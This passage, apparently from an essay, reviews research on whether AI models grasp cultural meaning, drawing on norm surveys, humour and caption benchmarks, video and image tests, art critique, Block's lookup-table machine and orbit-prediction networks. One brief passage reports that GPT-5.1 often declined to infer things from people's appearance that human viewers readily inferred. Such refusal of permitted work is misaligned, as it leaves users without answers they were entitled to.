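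Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlations averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviour that people tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour, though they call this provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. This fits what one would expect of a system that learns from written accounts. Travel guides, for example, warn tourists about kissing in the street but rarely explain when it is acceptable to chat.

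Asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, in the 16 societies where the researchers tried it. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they had given for the United States, though these were not especially close to what Americans had actually said. The models seem to rely on a somewhat inaccurate stereotype of America.

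The survey did not use representative samples, and on average 70% of the participants in each society were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its correlation with the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The researchers used newer models, including GPT-6, to review drafts of their paper but did not test them on the norms, so the best current models may do better.

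### The Thick Machine

Averages hide the cases in which it is hard to tell what someone meant. Munk, Olesen and Jacomy looked for these cases in an older experiment, *The Thick Machine* (2022), using Facebook reactions. In 2016 Facebook began to let people react to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as "like". The researchers compared these reactions to Ryle's wink, since a "haha" can express amusement, sarcasm or despair. They collected comments on public Danish pages by people who had also reacted to the post, and kept 175,000, with equal numbers for each reaction. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reaction from the words in the comment. The network was crude by today's standards, since it counted words, gave more weight to those that were rare in other comments, and ignored their order.

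The network was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Researchers from the same laboratory, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users, got 52% of their 188 predictions right. The researchers saw only the text, without the author's name or picture or the rest of the thread. They and the network also made similar mistakes. Both mistook "sad" for "angry" 22% of the time, and neither often confused "angry" with "love".

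The tie doesn't show that a word-counting network can interpret Danish comments as well as a Dane, because the players were at a disadvantage. "Love" is by far the most common of the five reactions on Danish pages, so the players guessed it too often, while the network was trained on a set in which all five were equally common.

Munk and colleagues cared more about the network's failures than its successes. They shared Geertz's aim of finding scenes in which several interpretations compete, and then working out a reading. They did not want to build Goodenough's set of rules for passing as a native, and a neural network would not have given them explicit rules anyway. Where the network succeeded, there was usually little to interpret, as when someone swore about a burglary at a clubhouse and clicked "angry". The failures were stranger, such as a comment under an update saying that a driver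 had died after a crash. The commenter addressed a friend by name, remarked that it had been pretty bad after all, and clicked "haha", but the network had predicted "sad". An ethnographer would want to know who the friend was and what the two had said to each other before.

A model can also fail because the method is weak, and Munk and colleagues concede that a better one might have recognised some of the sarcasm. Their idea should therefore work better as models improve, because the comments a good model still misreads are more likely to be ambiguous. Munk and colleagues did not ask the commenters what they had meant, so it is unclear how many of them could have answered.

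### Votes for stories and jokes

People often know that a story works without being able to say why. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a group's taste can be put into words. They gathered 2.8 million texts, including stories, jokes, news articles and academic papers, with records of which people had voted for, published or given prizes to. For each kind of choice, they compared two predictors. The first received only scores on explicit criteria that language models had proposed and applied, such as whether small tensions in a story keep the reader turning pages. The second learned from the texts themselves and people's recorded choices.

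A predictor's score was how often it ranked a text that people had favoured above one that they had not, so random guessing would score 0.5. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the first predictor scored 0.665 and the second 0.792. The explicit criteria therefore captured 57% of the second predictor's advantage over chance (0.165 of 0.292). For jokes on Reddit, they captured about 85%. This surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest things to put into words.

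The criteria tended to miss more in the kinds of choice where more people took part in the judgement. This fits Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge is collective. But the result is also awkward for him, because the second predictor, a small language model that had never posted to the forum, learned some of the taste that the criteria left out just from texts and votes. If that taste is tacit knowledge, a system can acquire some of it by observation alone.

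Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations, but not to have shown that tacit knowledge is the right one. Two people who read texts that the criteria had undervalued noticed that many were clearly written, had a twist or felt new. Those qualities are easy to name, but it is hard to specify what makes a twist good. Votes are also only a rough guide to whether a story moved anyone, since readers also vote for stories because they are clever or short.

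### Choosing the funnier caption

Much of the research on humour uses *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, in which readers send in captions for a cartoon and other readers vote on them. *Anamnesis* (2026), a paper on simulating survey answers with language models, gives an example of two captions that models must choose between. Both sound like an estate agent with a difficult property, but "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today" beat "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center."

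Models used to be bad at this. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which they fell well short of people, and one from 2024 that found systematic differences between the models' rankings and those of the crowd. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, then trained a vision-language model for the task in three stages:

1. The model read podcast transcripts, books and commentary about captions, mixed with general text.
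2. It learned from 5,163 worked examples. Each identified what was out of place in a cartoon and how a caption made sense of it.
3. The researchers rewarded it for choosing the right caption, with extra credit for reasoning that referred to what was in the picture and followed professional advice on style.

On cartoons it had not seen in training, the largest version chose the crowd's favourite of two captions 76.1% of the time, up from 55.6% before the training. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 62.9%, and 21 graduate students scored 65.6%. The students are a rough stand-in for people in general, since they belonged to the researchers' own group and answered only 15 questions. A professional with long experience of the contest, who was on the research team, got every answer right.

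The trained model's advantage disappeared when the two captions were ranked closer together. Given one caption that the crowd had ranked in the thirties and another from the low three hundreds, it picked the higher-ranked one 50.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the students and 40% for the professional. None did much better than chance. Vural and colleagues attribute the professional's low score to a difference in taste, since experts look for originality and craft while the crowd prefers jokes that are easy to get. A caption's exact place that far down the list may also be mostly luck. If Vural and colleagues are right about taste, there may be no single answer to which caption is funnier, and a model can only learn what a particular audience finds funny.

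### Explaining the joke

A person can get a joke without finding it funny, so *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumorBench, which tests only whether a model can explain a joke. The model reads a caption and a written description of the cartoon, then explains the joke in under 200 words. Another model checks whether the explanation includes each point the researchers consider essential. In one cartoon, a politician tells some woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation has to say that people call politicians weasels and that the word also has its literal meaning here.

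The best model, o3, covered 87.5% of the points, and several others covered about 80%. These scores are slightly too high, because the grading model gave more credit than human graders did. On the 100 points that models missed most often, o3 covered about 60%. None of the models explained a cartoon in which an elf at a laptop says of a message from Santa that "it goes way, way beyond jolly". The joke is that Santa is the elf's boss and has made a pass at him. Narad and colleagues think people would find several of the hard jokes easy, but they give no scores for people. Models are also bound to score poorly on jokes chosen because models missed them.

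o3 was the best at explaining jokes but did worse than the graduate students at choosing between them. The two tests used different material, and only one required o3 to look at pictures, but it makes sense that a model could be better at one task than the other. Explaining a joke requires finding a hidden connection, while choosing the funnier caption also requires knowledge of the audience. Narad and colleagues found that models improved at explaining jokes after extra training on subjects such as mathematics and code alone. That training is not what Collins means by socialisation, though the models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing.

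Vural and colleagues' model had the opposite strengths. Their training raised a medium-sized version's success rate at choosing captions to 68%, compared with 58% for the best result from careful prompting. Its explanations of why one caption was funnier, graded by another AI model, scored 0.28 out of 1, up from 0.23.

One example published by Vural and colleagues shows how poor the model's reasons can be. In the cartoon, a wolf in a clothes shop tries on a sheepskin while a salesman holds up a zebra skin. The expert chose the caption "You say cliche, I say classic", explaining that a wolf in sheep's clothing is a cliché, but the disguise works for a wolf that wants to catch sheep. The model chose "You're gonna KILL in that outfit", and its explanation described monsters with horns and never mentioned a wolf or a sheep. Vural and colleagues present this as a case in which model and expert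 reason in similar steps but reach different conclusions, which seems too generous. The model may have misread the drawing, a weakness that tests on images measure more directly.

### Results that could change minds

If meaning is public, models should be weak on other countries' manners mainly because they were trained on too little text about those manners. Researchers could test this by counting how often people in each society write about each behaviour and checking whether accuracy rises with the amount of writing. If it did, Geertz's followers could expect the gap to close as developers collect more text. If models still couldn't distinguish Algerian manners from Saudi ones after training on plenty of text about both, that would count against the view that meaning is public.

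People who think that only participants understand could test their view by having newcomers to Algiers and a model with access to current Algerian writing estimate local norms every month. If they are right, the newcomers should soon become more accurate than the model about things that nobody writes about, such as when to talk and when to keep quiet. If that didn't happen, it would be hard to say what taking part had taught the newcomers that reading could not.

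If feeling is a means to understanding, a system without feelings should make more errors where people's feelings are strongest. To test this, readers on the writing forum could report which stories had made them cry. If a predictor did as well on those stories as on the merely clever ones, that would count against the claim that knowing what moves people requires feelings, though not against the view that feeling is part of understanding.

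Staal's claim that rites are rules without meaning can also be tested. If it is right, knowing what participants say a rite means should not help anyone predict which departures from it they will accept. Researchers could give one predictor only the rules of a burial and another the rules plus the family's explanations. If the second better predicted whether Ruth's family would accept flowers instead of earth, the explanations would contain information about the rite that the rules do not.

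Underdetermination is the hardest view to test by prediction, because incompatible accounts of a mourner can make exactly the same predictions. The most relevant evidence would come from models trained on the writing of different societies. If these models predicted the same funeral equally well but explained it in incompatible ways, they would be an actual example of Quine's two linguists. If they all explained it the same way, that would suggest that ordinary writing contains enough shared assumptions to single out one explanation.

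## How well do AI systems read rituals, gestures and art from images and video?

Tests that use pictures and film require a model to work out what people are doing. A survey question about kissing at the cinema already names the act, but someone sitting in the row behind would have to tell whether the couple were kissing or whispering. These visual tests are the closest thing researchers have to a test of understanding from observation alone, although most of the models have also read about the customs shown. Even with that advantage, the models often get the customs wrong.

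### Three fish or four

If a guest at a celebration in Japan gives the hosts a plate painted with four koi, the gift is offensive, because a Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", whereas a plate with three koi would be unremarkable. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, September 2026) tested 21 models on 3,272 pairs of pictures showing contrasts like this one, from 16 countries. The two pictures in a pair are meant to differ only in the detail that matters. The model sees one picture at a time, is told which country it is set in, and decides whether the behaviour is culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral there. It scores only if it is right about both pictures.

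Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, labeling both pictures correctly in 25.3% of the pairs. Guessing at random among the three labels would succeed about 11% of the time (1/3 × 1/3). Guessing only between "meaningful" and "neutral" would raise that to about 16%, because 63.7% of the pairs have one picture of each kind and a guesser would get a quarter of those right. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 16.3%.

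People would not score 100% either. The researchers asked three people from the relevant country to label each pair and kept the labels that a majority agreed on. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that a typical local agreed with the majority on 85% of single pictures. She would then get both pictures right in about 72% of pairs.

Only 7% of the pairs are real photographs. An image generator made both pictures in 65% of the pairs, and in the other 28%, another program edited one picture to make the other, for instance by turning a red envelope yellow. The three models that Yerukola and colleagues examined most closely did worst on the real photographs, so a model looking at a real dinner party might do worse than these scores suggest. The same three models were better at recognising meaningful behaviour than offensive behaviour.

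People avoid standing their chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, so few photographs show it. Observers of customs generally face the same problem. They see many correct performances and very few mistakes, though the mistakes, and how people react to them, would reveal the most about the rule.

### What a written description adds

To find out where the models went wrong, Yerukola and colleagues also gave them the written descriptions the team had used to generate or find the pictures. The scores are percentages of pairs.

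| Model | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |

GPT-5.2's score doubled when a description replaced the picture, probably partly because it had trouble seeing what was in the pictures. But the description also singles out the relevant detail. A picture of a dinner contains chopsticks, rice, napkins and perhaps a window. The description mentions that the chopsticks are standing upright in the rice, because the AI model that wrote it was working from a statement of the custom. In Geertz's terms the description is thin, since it leaves out what upright chopsticks mean, but only someone who already had the thick description would have known to include that detail.

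GPT-5.2 still got more than half of the pairs wrong when it was given the decisive fact in writing, so poor vision can't explain those errors. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that the models have more trouble judging what behaviour means locally than seeing it. This fits the surveys of 90 societies, in which models were poor at telling which societies would object to which behaviours.

The task itself may be part of the obstacle, though. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on about 64,000 generated pictures with written explanations, and its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's. The training pictures left out the customs in the test, so the model had probably learned what sort of detail to look for and how to use the three labels. It improved a lot on neutral and offensive pictures but hardly at all on meaningful ones.

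A more direct test checks whether a model that misinterprets a scene has detected the relevant details. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, paired each of 200 questions about real videos with a simpler question about something a viewer would have to notice to answer the main one. Six of the seven models answered between 70.5% and 86% of the simpler questions correctly, but scored 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower on the main ones. The questions are more about movement, viewpoint and people's immediate aims than about customs, but the results show that a model can identify a relevant detail and still fail to infer what follows from it.

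GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when *NORMVIZ* came out, so the best scores on the fish and the chopsticks may already be higher. The more lasting result in the table is that a sentence picking out the right detail helps models more than the picture does.

### Festivals of fire

People light large fires to celebrate and worship, and fires also break out by accident. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) showed 77 pictures of fires to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The models recognised Burning Man, an American desert festival, in 60% to 100% of its pictures, but none recognised the torch festival of the Yi people in China in any of its pictures.

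Yu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the West, but fame seems to matter more in their results. No model recognised more than 10% of the pictures of Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, while GPT-4o recognised 43% of the pictures of Inti Raymi, a Peruvian festival.

The test also measures only whether a model can name a festival. A traveller who had never heard of the Yi would score zero too, although she might see that people were celebrating, notice who lit the first torch and guess that the order mattered. Someone who can name Burning Man may not know why people there burn a wooden effigy.

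The more alarming result concerns ten pictures of emergencies, on which nine models made ten mistakes in 90 answers. One version of Qwen2.5-VL labelled a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled an emergency as Las Fallas, a Spanish festival. However, the researchers had told the models, "Please identify the cultural event or tradition shown in this image," and a person given that instruction would also look for a tradition. Yu and colleagues chose the wording as a worst case but did not test it on people, so nobody knows how many people would have named a festival.

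The study also has fewer than nine pictures, on average, for each festival or for the emergencies, and its worked examples don't match its results. In one example, GPT-4o identifies the Yi torch festival from the fires and the clothing, but its accuracy on that festival is 0% in the study's tables. The study is decent evidence that the models of 2025 knew famous festivals far better than obscure ones, but weak evidence about how they reason.

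### Social scenes on film

AI models do far worse than people on the video tests that include a human comparison, even though video should help by showing what happened before and after a given moment.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,077 videos from cameras that people wore in daily life. In one, the wearer's hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The viewer chooses what the wearer should do next from five options, then the best reason for it. The best choice is to get to dry ground first, since stepping straight in would be unsafe and moving away would be unhelpful. People got both the action and the reason right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

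The researchers read the models' reasoning on 100 of the questions. More than 70% of the errors were about norms, such as putting politeness ahead of safety, and fewer than 25% were about what was in the video. The comparison with people is a little unfair because the models received one frame per second, all laid out in a single image, so a glance or a flinch could fall between frames. The test also leaves out scenes that people disagree about, because two people had to agree on the answer to each question.

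Replacing the video with a written description lowered scores on *EGONORMIA*, the opposite of the effect in *NORMVIZ*. GPT-4o fell from 39.8% to 21.0%, and three other models showed similar drops. This is probably because the descriptions were produced differently. In *NORMVIZ* the description came from a statement of the custom, so it was bound to contain the detail that mattered. For *EGONORMIA* an AI model described an existing video and could easily leave out whatever the answer depended on. Working from one of these descriptions, OpenAI's o3-mini mistook housework for entertainment and missed that the women needed help. Testimony is therefore not always better than watching, and it helps most when it comes from someone who knows what is important in the scene.

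*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models understand relationships and feelings in 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85% of the questions about what was visible, but only 54% of those about emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships. Across all the models, a common mistake was to miss differences in rank, such as taking bosses and employees for colleagues, or coaches and players for teammates. They also took two friends for teammates even though the friends wore different teams' shirts.

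People scored 74.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.5% and GPT-5.1 39.0% on 200 questions that Kong and colleagues picked because models tended to fail them. The gap on ordinary clips is probably smaller. GPT-5.1 often declined to draw conclusions from people's appearance, while the human viewers readily did so. Some of its errors may therefore reflect caution learned in training more than an inability to interpret the scene.

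When Kong and colleagues removed the sound from the clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4% of its accuracy. Perhaps most of what a viewer needs in these clips is visible, or perhaps the model makes poor use of what people say. The second explanation seems more likely, because a person watching a family argument without sound would miss much of what it was about.

Online videos often mean something other than what they show, as when an editor adds a song that turns a clumsy dance into a political joke. *ViMU* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on 588 such videos. GPT-5.2 scored 73% at explaining what a video meant, but only 17% at identifying its rhetorical devices and 21% at identifying the social attitudes it conveyed. The high score may be partly due to a closely related model, GPT-5.4, having drafted the annotations before people checked them. The low scores are weaker evidence of misunderstanding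 than they seem, because many people who get a joke would struggle to say whether it worked by incongruity or exaggeration.

### Learning from film without captions

All these models were trained on enormous amounts of text before they were given the pictures. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) came closer to studying learning from observation alone. One of its models, V-JEPA 2, learned by predicting missing parts of about a million hours of video.

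A model like this can't answer questions in words, so they tested it by comparison:

1. They showed 245 people three short clips at a time. Each clip was three seconds long and showed two people doing something together.
2. The participants chose the odd one out, and did so 49,484 times in all. Two clips that people often left together count as similar.
3. The researchers measured how similar the same clips were in the numbers that V-JEPA 2 uses to represent them.
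4. They calculated how much of the variation in people's judgements the model's similarities accounted for. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the most that they could expect from any model was about 21%.

V-JEPA 2 accounted for 8.6%. A language model given only one-sentence captions of the clips accounted for 13.4%, more than any of the video models. So even after training on a vast amount of video, V-JEPA 2 captured less of how people sort social scenes than the language model did. But the captions already included human interpretation, since a person had watched each clip and decided, for example, whether one figure was comforting the other or holding him back.

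Garcia and Isik then trained V-JEPA 2 further on people's choices about 200 of the clips and tested it on the other 50. Its figure doubled to 17.2%, higher than that of the captions. A sister model improved less when they trained it to copy the similarities between captions than when they trained it on people's choices. The participants had only picked the odd one out, without explaining why. The clips therefore contained much of the relevant information, but the model needed some guidance about which differences people care about. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's hope that a few human assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data.

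Sorting clips as people do is still far from knowing what the scenes mean. Someone could group two handshakes together and separate them from a fight without knowing that one handshake sealed a sale and the other ended a feud, a difference that three seconds of film would rarely reveal to anyone.

### Art history exams

Researchers have tested knowledge about art much more often than interpretation of it. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, July 2026) tested twelve models on 871 questions from Italian school exercises on Renaissance painting and from American art history exams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, but 23.9% on filling in blanks in a text without a list of words to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and 6.2% on finding the wrong words in a passage.

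The twelve models together filled in roughly 57% of the blanks, so Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually bad at them. Its low score may have more to do with how it handles the format than with what it knows about painting, though some models may be able to recognise right answers without knowing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.8% across all seven formats, and GPT-5.5 averaged 80.0%. The English questions were all multiple choice, so part of the gap between formats could come from the language.

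About half of the questions had no picture. After adjusting for differences in format, language and model, Spinaci and colleagues found that including a picture lowered the odds of a right answer by about a quarter. This suggests that the models rely heavily on what they have read. Questions that can be answered from reading can't show whether a model also learns anything from looking at a painting.

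### Interpretations that experts accept

A better test of interpretation is to have a model interpret a work and let experts judge the result. *CARTBENCH* (April 2026) describes a small study that did this with 25 famous Chinese works. Four models, Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5-mini, GLM-4.6V and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to go beyond the standard account of each work while staying true to what was in the picture. Two art graduate students and a professor first rejected interpretations that were plainly wrong. The share they accepted ranged from 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The rejected interpretations mostly placed a work in the wrong dynasty or misread something important in it.

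The accepted interpretations scored about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant competent and 4 meant clearly distinctive and well supported. This is a respectable result, and it counts against the idea that a model can only describe what a picture shows. But critics have written about these works for a long time. The experts could judge whether an interpretation departed from the usual one, but they could hardly have known whether a less familiar author had already published it.

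Some questions in the same benchmark require more expertise. Qwen3-VL-235B correctly answered 88% to 94% of questions about such things as a work's subject and composition, but only 56% of those that required identifying its period from its style. When ten models had to pick the original from ten pairs of an original and an imitation, none got more than six right, while guessing would average five. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models.

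In a larger study, *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write critiques of works from six traditions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these against expert critiques, and the researchers adjusted its grades to match human ones. The models differed most in how deeply they interpreted a work, and much less in how well they wrote. For example, one model gave generic praise to a Ming-dynasty painting of a farewell, while the expert discussed specific brush techniques and the conventions of farewell pictures. Critiques of Western art scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale than critiques of Chinese art. Part of this gap could come from the grading, since Claude Opus 4.5 may also know Western art better.

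The human graders' disagreements may matter more than the models' scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.54 on a critique's coverage and readability, but only 0.35 on its accuracy, depth and fit with the culture. No model could agree closely with all of them. If critics legitimately differ about what a painting means, a single score for "correct interpretation" makes little sense. A more reasonable test is whether a model's interpretations stay within the range that informed people would defend. The experts in *CARTBENCH* applied this kind of test when they rejected implausible interpretations, and they agreed moderately well, and for some models substantially, about which ones to reject.

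### A custom that nobody has written about

The customs in *NORMVIZ* all came from existing collections of written statements about culture, so a model that counts four fish on a plate may just be applying a sentence it has read about the number four in Japan. This kind of recognition is useful, but a model could do it without being able to work out the meaning of anything unfamiliar. To distinguish recognition from interpretation, researchers would need film of a practice that appears nowhere in the training text.

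Suppose that Ruth's family has always thrown the earth with the left hand, and that nobody has written this down. Researchers film a dozen of the family's burials without sound. Nearly everyone uses the left hand, but nearly everyone also stands north of the grave, because the path is there. The researchers then show a model two new clips, one of a mourner throwing the earth with her right hand and one of a mourner standing to the south. They ask the model which clip would upset the family, and check its answer against the one Ruth's cousins give.

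Counting how often each habit occurs would not help, because both are equally regular. The model would have to notice that in one film a boy uses his right hand and his grandmother gently moves the earth to his left, and that in another an uncle stands to the south and nobody looks up.

A model could guess the answer in this version of the test because it has read that many cultures attach importance to the left and right hands. Researchers would therefore need to test several customs, including some with rules that no outsider would expect, and ask the model the same questions without the films to measure how often it guesses correctly. They should also show the films to people who have never met the family. If both these strangers and the model failed until a cousin explained the rule, the films would lack the information needed to work it out. If only the model failed, the strangers would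 have drawn on something it lacked, perhaps the experience of having their own hands corrected as children.

Researchers could next add the sound, then the family's explanations, to measure how much testimony contributes at each step. They could use each custom only once, as with Collins and Thorne's puzzles.

Even a model that passed would have been trained on written accounts of thousands of other funerals, so a test of learning from observation alone would need a system like V-JEPA 2. That system couldn't answer in words which mourner had made a mistake. But researchers could stop the film when the boy raises his right hand and check whether the system predicts that his grandmother will reach for it.

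## Does accurate prediction show a grasp of reasons?

Suppose a system trained on silent film correctly predicts that the grandmother will reach for the boy's hand. It may have worked out that the family cares which hand throws the earth, or it may have learned only that old women often touch small boys standing beside them. Either explanation fits the prediction, so deciding between them requires evidence about what else the system can do or how it works inside.

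### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that a machine could reply as sensibly as a person in every possible conversation and have no intelligence at all. His machine holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of different conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

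1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

Ned Block imagined a machine that converses with a judge by looking up stored replies. If the judge mentions that her brother has died, the machine replies with condolences, and it can answer any question about why people send flowers. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer had thought of every clever thing it typed. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Dennett's test for whether something has beliefs is whether treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour. If Block is right, that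 test is too easy, because his machine would pass it.

In a later text in edX's philosophy course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block points out that throwing motions could be "a dance to get the ants off" if they had a different mental cause. Ryle said much the same about the wink. But Ryle's boys would soon behave differently, for instance when the teacher asked what was going on, whereas Block's machine would pass every such test. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a tester could discover this without opening the machine.

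### How big the table would have to be

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposed that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. This defends his argument well, but it gives us little reason to suspect that an actual AI system is a lookup table.

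The survey of American manners covered 37 behaviours in 15 situations, so a table of its answers needs only 555 entries. Each added yes-or-no detail, such as whether a child is present or the person is ill, doubles the table. Ten details would bring it to 555 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 568,320 entries, and forty would bring it to about 610 trillion. A large language model could store the table with ten details but not the one with forty, and nobody has written down the answers for either. A model that judges such cases well must therefore be using regularities that cover many cases.

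Block considered a definition of intelligence that excludes machines whose workings grow explosively in this way. He answered that anyone who adopts it concedes that inner workings matter. He also imagined a computer that predicts a philosopher's every word by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. The computer would need no giant table, but he did not think it would be doing philosophy.

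The argument from size therefore rules out a table, but it doesn't establish which regularities a system has found. A model could correctly judge that belching in church is inappropriate by using the rule that Americans dislike bodily noises in quiet rooms, without understanding why people want a church to be quiet.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that the planets' orbits are ellipses, which let him predict where the planets would be. He could not explain why the orbits had that shape, but Isaac Newton later did with his law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would go from predicting orbits to finding the law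 of gravity by itself.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

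They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. In five samples it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and not on distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

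Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models whose training data certainly included writing about Newton: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces.

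Newer models can sometimes find laws they cannot have read about. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses invented worlds with their own physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. GPT-5.5 got the individual rules right in all five, but failed three because it organised the rules badly.

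Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues is closer to the problem of social meaning. They trained networks on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a board. The networks then predicted moves that were nearly all legal. But when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended on the whole board, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, one network scored 0.63 at telling boards apart when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when they didn't. A system that learned about funerals in this way might fail to distinguish two families who do the same things for different reasons.

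### The better predictor had the worse explanation

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network treated neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. It never learned an accurate map of space, which it needed to work out distances.

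Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. To find out what each network had learned, they tested how accurately a simple formula could calculate the forces, or the shape of the ellipse, from the network's internal numbers.

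| Past positions available | Accuracy for forces (R²) | Accuracy for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that could use only two of a planet's positions had to calculate the gravitational force to predict the next one, while a network that could use a hundred could fit an ellipse to them and extend it. So the same type of network can learn either Kepler's description of orbits or Newton's explanation of them. The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions because errors in single positions affected it less, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favor the one that had learned less about gravity.

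Liu and colleagues tried limiting the model to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more. Nobody knows the corresponding restriction for funerals. Mourners, unlike planets, can also explain what they do, and a language model reads what they write. The orbit studies are therefore better evidence about learning from silent film than from testimony.

### Good definitions and bad rhymes

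A model that learns from testimony may be able to state a reason but not use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name this problem after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus. A language model might define it perfectly and still write bad ones.

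They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts that it had defined correctly:

- The models gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time when they had to say whether something was an example of the concept. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The published figure is 55%, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%.
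- They failed 40% of the time when they had to write an example that met certain conditions.
- They also failed 40% of the time when they had to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly labeled the word as not rhyming. In another test, models produced examples and later classified them. GPT-4o's classifications conflicted with its earlier answers about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step.

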